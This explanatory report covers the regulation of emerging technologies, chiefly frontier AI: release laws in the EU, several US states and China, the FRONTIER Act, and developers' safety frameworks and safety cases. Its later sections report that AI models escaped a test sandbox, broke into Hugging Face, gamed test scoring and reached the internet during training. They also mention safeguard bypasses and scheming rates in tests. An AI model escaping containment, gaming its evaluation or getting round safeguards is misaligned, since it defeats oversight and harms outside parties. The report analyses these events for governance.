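Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, judged against a statement of safety principles. The Act does not set stages of test mileage that a vehicle must complete first. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorisation specifies where and when the vehicle may drive itself, and a named company is responsible for how it behaves.

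The British government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, as the DMV can with a permit. It can also fine the company or order it to correct a fault. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and the government must monitor authorised vehicles and report on them every year. California's minimum mileage is easier to check, but Britain's standard tests more directly whether the car drives well enough. British officials have not yet had to use the Act against a large fleet. In 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

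### Writing the changes in advance

The DMV restricted Waymo after a series of incidents, but nothing required it to act at a particular point. Under planned adaptive regulation, the rule specifies when officials will reconsider it and what evidence they will use. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a report on a conference of researchers, regulators and companies, traces the idea to Lawrence McCray of MIT, who wanted each such rule to include a research programme on what its drafters did not know.

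For delivery drones, such a rule might work like this:

- A company may fly up to 50 drones for one year, after which the permission lapses unless the regulator renews it.
- It reports every flight, fall and near miss each month, in a fixed format.
- If more than 2 drones fall in any 100,000 flights, the fleet may not grow until an independent engineer has confirmed the cause and the repair.
- Part of the company's fee pays for research on a question that nobody has answered, such as how the batteries age in cold weather.

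A trigger works quickly but responds only to harm that somebody thought to measure, while a fixed review date requires officials to check even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. A company close to a trigger also has a reason to play down incidents, for example by recording a fall as a hard landing. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, warns that companies may respond to rules by getting round them.

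Whether a regulator can stop a project depends a lot on whether the permission or the restriction lapses. If a permission expires unless it is renewed, the company has to bring evidence. When a restriction expires, as under many "sunset" clauses, the public loses its protection unless officials act in time. Some rules have neither a date nor a trigger and stay in force long after the reason for them has gone. IRGC gives the example of cast metal parts, which regulators required to contain extra metal when casting was poorly understood. The requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well.

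The best-known American example of a review date is in the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its limits for major air pollutants every five years. Agency staff review the research, and an independent committee of scientists checks their work. The agency has often been late. A review without new evidence is also likely to repeat the old decision, and according to IRGC, research to fill gaps in knowledge is often the weakest part of such systems, even for air quality.

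### Does the threat of review deter investment?

Participants at the IRGC conference reported that companies want predictable rules and fear that revisions will only ever tighten them. That fear is not always justified, since the American rules on DNA experiments mostly loosened. Investors accept some risk of refusal. Industry witnesses told Congress in 1954 that companies would be substantially less willing to invest if they could spend large sums on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Congress left the bill unchanged, and the Power Reactor Development Company still built Fermi 1.

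The fear can still stop good projects. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision. In the model, nobody can learn whether a project is good for society until a company tries it, and undoing it then costs money.

Suppose a project would run for two equal periods and earn the company £1 million in each. There is a 60 per cent chance that the project is good and worth £10 million a period to society, including the company's profit. Otherwise it is bad and costs society £10 million a period. After the first period everyone learns whether it is good or bad, and closing it then would cost the company £5 million. If the regulator would close a bad project at that review, the company's expected profit in millions of pounds is 1 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.4, so the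 company never starts the project.

| Policy | Company's expected profit | Result | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the first period | −£0.4 million | The company does not start | Nothing |
| Promise not to review | £2 million | The project runs on even if it is bad | £4 million |
| Review, with £1 million compensation if closed | Nothing; it breaks even | The project starts and closes if it is bad | £6 million |

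A promise not to review is better than a review that scares the company away, but compensation is better than either. If compensation is impossible, the regulator might promise to close only the worst projects. Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that this would often work, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but not whether it has applied a lenient standard.

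The promise makes sense only if the project is good for society on average. If a bad project cost society £20 million a period instead of £10 million, the promise would lose £4 million. The technology in the earlier pilot example also fails to meet this condition, because it had an expected loss of 40 at full scale. When a hazard is poorly known, nobody can be confident that the project is good on average, so the result gives little support to a general promise of stability. It gives more support to paying part of a company's closing costs, although a company with generous cover might take on projects it should avoid.

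Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that the threat of review changes how companies behave. A company may act better to avoid a reversal, or it may make reversal more expensive. American and European authorities cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and Facebook later began to integrate the two services, which would make them more expensive to separate. A regulator can guard against this by making separability a condition of approval.

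### What makes a decision point real

A regulator can judge before the first stage begins whether it will be able to refuse the next one. Five conditions matter most:

- **The default is no.** If the evidence is missing or the deadline passes, the project stays at its present size.
- **Little is at stake between one decision and the next.** The company has not yet built the factory, hired the staff or signed the contracts that only the next stage would justify.
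- **Partial refusal is possible.** The regulator can remove one road, one use or one group of customers without closing everything.
- **The grounds for refusal, and for return, are in writing beforehand.** The company can then price the risk, and officials do not have to invent a standard under pressure.
- **Whoever decides can afford to say no.** A regulator whose budget or reputation depends on the project's success cannot, and outsiders should then be able to take the decision to court.

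The company's customers can undermine all five. Suppose a hospital starts receiving blood by drone during a trial and sells its delivery vans. If the drones then prove unreliable, grounding them could kill patients, so the regulator will probably let them keep flying. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the hospital to keep its vans until the trial ends, but the hospital would then have to pay for two delivery services at once.

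## Laws on releasing frontier AI models

In most places the developer of a frontier AI model decides when to release it. The law requires some documents beforehand and some reports afterwards, but no official has to approve the release. The US government nevertheless made a company withdraw two models in June 2026, using powers meant for controlling exports.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which officials identify mainly by the computation used in training. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, so a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, provides it. Developers can sign the code or show in some other way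 that they comply with the Act.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sets written criteria in advance for how much systemic risk it will accept. It then tests the model, judges the remaining risk, and goes ahead only if that risk meets the criteria. It explains the decision in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but can release the model without waiting for a reply. Afterwards it must monitor the model, keep the report up to date, and report serious incidents within deadlines that range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

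The developer therefore judges the residual risk, as the provider of a high-risk system does, but officials can see its reasoning. Since 2 August 2026 they have also been able to act on it. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation if the documents are not enough, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

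The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in these dealings, so the earlier date probably comes from the letters. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

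In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from three policy organisations and several researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results independently, and to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing a model from the market.

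The letter identifies a real weakness. The AI Office needs people who can test a frontier model, and they start work after the model's public release. Developers replace their best models every few months, so few people may still be using the model by the time an investigation ends. The findings would still help officials judge the developer's next report.

### California, New York and Illinois

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes laws passed by three American states as a deliberately coordinated set. The first was California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish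 a report with each new model that includes a summary of their risk assessment.

After release, the developer must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The law protects employees who report dangers, and each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

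New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The New York act allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, but it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers.

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety plan and an annual audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Akerman, another law firm, notes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that developers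 follow their own plans. In Illinois the auditor will check this, but a company could pass by following a weak plan.

None of the three laws limits how much risk a developer may take, though earlier versions did. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

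*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the best defence of the modest approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" like Collingridge's, except that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies a role in checking the companies' claims.

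That is a good argument for disclosure, but it depends on the checking, which is the less developed half. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic.)

### Britain and China

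Britain has relied mainly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release if developers give it access, but it cannot block a release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among those that spent the weeks before launch testing the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two models withdrawn in June.

China comes closer to requiring prior approval. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can order the company to correct a fault or suspend the service. But the assessment largely concerns what a model produces, including politically forbidden content. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

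| Law | Due before or at release | Due after release | Who judges residual risk | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessment and model report | Monitoring, incident reports, answers to the AI Office | The developer; officials may review the judgement later | The Commission, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plan and a report on the model | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | The developer | No official has a veto |
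| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | No official has a veto |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Much as in California, with the plan due from 2028 | Incident reports; annual audit from 2028 | The developer; the auditor checks that it follows its plan | No official has a veto |
| China's 2023 rules | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Correction of faults that officials identify | The developer first, then officials | The authorities |

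### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models were covered. The order stated that the part setting up this arrangement did not authorise mandatory licensing.

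A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, for selected partners working on cyber defence, had fewer safeguards.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could do the same things, and the company maintained that the method gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

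On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. The same day OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the launch to around 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

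The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. In *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, Smillie (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not describe those changes.

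### Stages without published criteria

These releases had some features of staged oversight. Access widened in steps, and officials could refuse the next step or allow one group of users without allowing everyone. Officials also showed that they could stop the use of a model within hours, even one that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people. They could do this because people reached the models through servers that Anthropic could cut off. If Anthropic had let people download the models, the order could not have recalled the copies.

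Nobody published the grounds for refusing a release or the conditions for resuming it. Waymo knows what it must prove to return to Californian freeways, but outsiders still do not know exactly what Anthropic had to prove, or how officials chose the organisations that could use GPT-5.6.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Officials who learn of a way around a model's safeguards cannot immediately tell how much misuse it allows, and an 18-day suspension does far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and address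 security risks.

Anthropic objected that one narrow weakness was no reason to recall a model. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying that standard would halt nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to have the legal power to block unsafe models, through an open, fair process based on technical facts. OpenAI accepted the limited launch but opposed making limited access the long-term default. CNA reported that Altman thought extensive testing was reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers".

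Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the weakness, but it reports that the government's own testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If weaker models already on sale could do as much, suspending Fable did little to reduce the risk. The government may have known of something worse, but it has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified.

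Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, because they distinguish between Americans and foreigners, while a way around the safeguards would work for either. A judge applying the European proportionality test might well have asked why the order barred a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes the researcher Jonathan Iwry, who describes "a backdoor licensing regime" built out of older powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has since joined OpenAI, complains that the system has no consistent rules or firm limits. Other critics worry that the government could favour some companies, and that companies it treated unfairly would be unable to appeal. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Nobody has shown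 that this dispute influenced the order, but officials could more easily answer the suspicion that it did if they had followed published rules.

The limited launches were also weak as trials. Vetted organisations are unlikely to include the attackers that officials fear, so a few weeks without incident among 20 of them are little evidence about misuse after a general release. The preview gave defenders time to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had the same tool, and OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people. If a preview is meant to give defenders a head start, its length should depend on how fast they can make repairs.

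On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft of the promised voluntary framework with several companies. It had no plans to publish the framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to do well on them and attackers might learn from them. But officials could publish the deadlines, the grounds for delay and any right of appeal without those risks.

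### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would put such a process into law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The very largest would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would have access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

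The verifier would have a definition of "good enough" to work with, which Illinois's auditors lack. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This is a weaker demand than ALARP, as an invented example shows:

- A model has benefits worth $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion.
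- The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes.
- A further safeguard would cost $100 million and halve the chance of disaster, which would avert an expected loss of $5 billion.

ALARP would require the safeguard but the bill's definition would not, though the minimum standards that officials must write for safety plans might. Whether the model passes also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows well. The same model would fail if that chance were above 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much.

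The developer would choose its own verifier, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. To guard against this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. The government would also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The U.S. House of Representatives text shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence. The government could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning verifiers itself.

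A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then order the model suspended or restricted. The order could cover the model's development or internal use as well as its release, and could be limited to certain users or purposes. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

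These rules would have supplied much of what was missing in June. They would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could still try to justify an order on other grounds, such as export policy.

### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its main provisions, which resemble the FRONTIER Act's in most respects:

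| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |
| Source of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
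| Time to report imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce; a judge can review a final order | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

The last row of the table matters most. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to hear from the company and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. Either way, the Secretary could stop the model without a judge's approval. The company could generally go to court only after a final order, so it would bear any losses from a false alarm until then. Under Anthropic's draft, the model normally stays in use until a judge decides, so the public bears the risk of harm in the meantime. A judge would be a useful check on an official acting from political motives, but would have to understand difficult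 technical evidence quickly.

Anthropic would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but evaluators might still fear that an unfavorable result would lose them the next contract. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the events of June, Anthropic has a clear interest in making a suspension harder, although it has also proposed more federal control than most of its competitors have.

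### Does "imminent" come too late?

Both proposals let the government stop a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, counts this limit among the bill's strengths, because specialists would do the routine work and officials would intervene only in an emergency. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, also supports the bill but wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies close gaps in their safeguards.

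A verifier might conclude that a model's risks outweigh its benefits when nobody can point to an attack in preparation. The safeguards would be inadequate by the bill's definition, but the Secretary might have to wait until the danger was imminent to issue an order. If the developer had let people download the model by then, the order could not remove their copies. Better safeguards can also take months to build. The German constitutional court's rule, that the state must act at a lower probability when the possible harm is worse, does not require the harm to be imminent.

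Supporters of the high threshold can cite the June orders. A recall can affect millions of people, and an official allowed to act on any serious worry can find one about almost any new model. A strict test also gives a judge something definite to check. But evidence that harm is imminent is scarcest when a hazard is poorly known, which is when a government most needs to limit exposure.

The FRONTIER Act's wording may be looser than either side assumes. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present chance of a disaster that is still years away. Under that reading, a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year already poses a present risk. Judges could accept this reading, which would give the Secretary much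 wider powers, or they could decide that "imminent" must add a further requirement. Congress would do better to settle which meaning it intends before it passes the bill.

A law could also match officials' powers to how easily a release can be reversed. If the developer can shut off access in an hour, late intervention is tolerable for some harms. Officials have to decide before release whether to restrict a model that people can download. For cases in between, they could set a deadline for repairs or freeze the number of users, and keep full suspension for emergencies.

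### The bills in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The revision would preserve state laws with stronger protections (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan published a summary on 19 November but not the full text. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

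A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would also cover internal use.

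Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the argument over state powers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

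Rules on release miss the conduct that led to the harm because the model was still being tested, but a lawsuit can address it. The judge may also have to decide what precautions a careful developer should take, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer's own plan. A ruling on this would give other companies a standard to follow and a reason to watch their agents during tests.

But a case like this can take years, and damages do little to deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. The suit may be more useful for the facts it uncovers. If it goes ahead, California can demand internal records through the court and question employees under oath about what OpenAI knew of the danger before the test began.

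## How AI developers judge residual risk

The laws on frontier models mostly leave developers to judge residual risk themselves. The largest developers do so under safety frameworks, which are policies they write and can rewrite. A framework usually has five steps:

1. The company sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model to see whether the model has reached one.
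3. If so, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft.
4. Staff set out the evidence that the remaining risk is low enough, in a safety case or a risk report.
5. Named executives accept that risk or hold the model back.

OpenAI went through these steps with a model called Astra. The company's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Without waiting for proof, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) it released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger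 protections, as its first model at the Critical level.

### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much in common. The Anthropic column below draws on the 8 July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The OpenAI column draws on its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's triggers and documents.

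| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons; a chance for misaligned systems to commit sabotage; automation of AI research | "High" ability (safeguards before release) or "Critical" ability (safeguards during development too) | Alerts tied to "critical capability levels" |
| What counts as enough evidence | A risk report that explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the company assesses |
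| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | A governance body within the company |
| Whether a rival's conduct can change the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the February 2025 version |

None of these standards of evidence is numerical. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but concedes that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good one. In February it admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic (2026)).

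OpenAI's thresholds were also less settled than they looked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the 2025 version, found that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August because its models were reaching levels it had mostly imagined in 2023.

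Anthropic defends loose standards on the grounds that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid for abilities nobody has seen yet. The German constitutional court gave a similar reason in the Kalkar case for keeping figures out of the Atomic Energy Act. But Anthropic applies the loose standard to itself, whereas in the German case a public authority applied it to the company.

### When a rival takes the risk

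In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its rivals, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. It accepts that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

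Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, replies that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. Both points can be true, and they suggest that outsiders should not treat a voluntary policy as a guarantee.

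OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Suppose five companies each have a model that adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. A company that withholds its model lowers their combined added risk only from 5 percentage points to 4, and loses its customers. Each company may therefore decide to release its model, although all five would prefer that none did. If all five models would give an attacker the same help, withholding one reduces the risk even less.

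Mengesha classes Anthropic's earlier allowance for rivals as a relaxation of its commitments. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avert a shared catastrophe, and cooperation collapses when they do not know how much is enough. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. The register would let companies check one another's promises before a crisis, although a company might file a vague plan to keep its options open.

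### What a safety case should record

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares their use in older industries with the versions AI researchers have proposed. In the older industries, engineers first list the hazards, then try to design each one out, then reduce the likelihood or severity of those they cannot remove. They keep a hazard log throughout. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

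An entry in such a log for an AI agent might look like this:

- **Hazard:** the agent reaches the internet during a test.
- **Possible cause:** a mistake in the network settings.
- **Safeguards:** an isolated computer, and a monitor that can halt the test.
- **Evidence:** attempts by a separate team to get out, with the results.
- **Residual risk:** an unknown flaw that both safeguards miss.
- **Owner and next review:** a named executive, and a date before the next training run.

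AI developers already publish much of the evidence a safety case needs, such as test results and descriptions of their safeguards. Feakins and colleagues find that proposed AI safety cases don't explain how these pieces fit together. One cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. Most concentrate on tests of a finished model and say little about earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data. Aircraft engineers rely on a record of sound design decisions as well as tests, and don't treat the absence of crashes as enough to show that a plane is safe.

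The proposals also differ on which harms count. One considers only disasters that cost billions of dollars or kill thousands of people. A model that pursues the wrong goal might do little harm at first and great harm later, and it is unclear when a log of such disasters would have to include the model.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate residual risk with work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. A training method cut the rate at which models schemed in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The developer may then accept the remaining risk. But if the rate were 0.5 per cent and a million user tasks resembled the tests, the model would scheme 5,000 times. Real tasks may provoke scheming far less often, or more often, and the risk owner needs an argument for which is true.

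ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") has been recommended for cases where even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the expected harm infinite. ALARP does not solve that problem by itself. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its likelihood has infinite value, so no cost can be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company still needs a finite value for the harm, or a limit on its probability set by someone else.

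It also matters who owns the risk. Anthropic's chief executive makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The board and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company must approve a risk report only when its argument depends heavily on rivals' actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). This division is useful only if those providing assurance can contradict the owner.

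### Harm during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. The models escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated in August and concluded that the models were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

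A framework that covers only whether a model is safe to release would have missed this harm, as would the laws on release. Reducing the safeguards made the test more informative but also more dangerous. The first human trial of a medicine presents the same difficulty.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

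The new controls partly failed. On 20 September a model in training used a network fault to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI now divides its work into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run of this kind continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models behave in hard-to-predict ways at each new level of ability.

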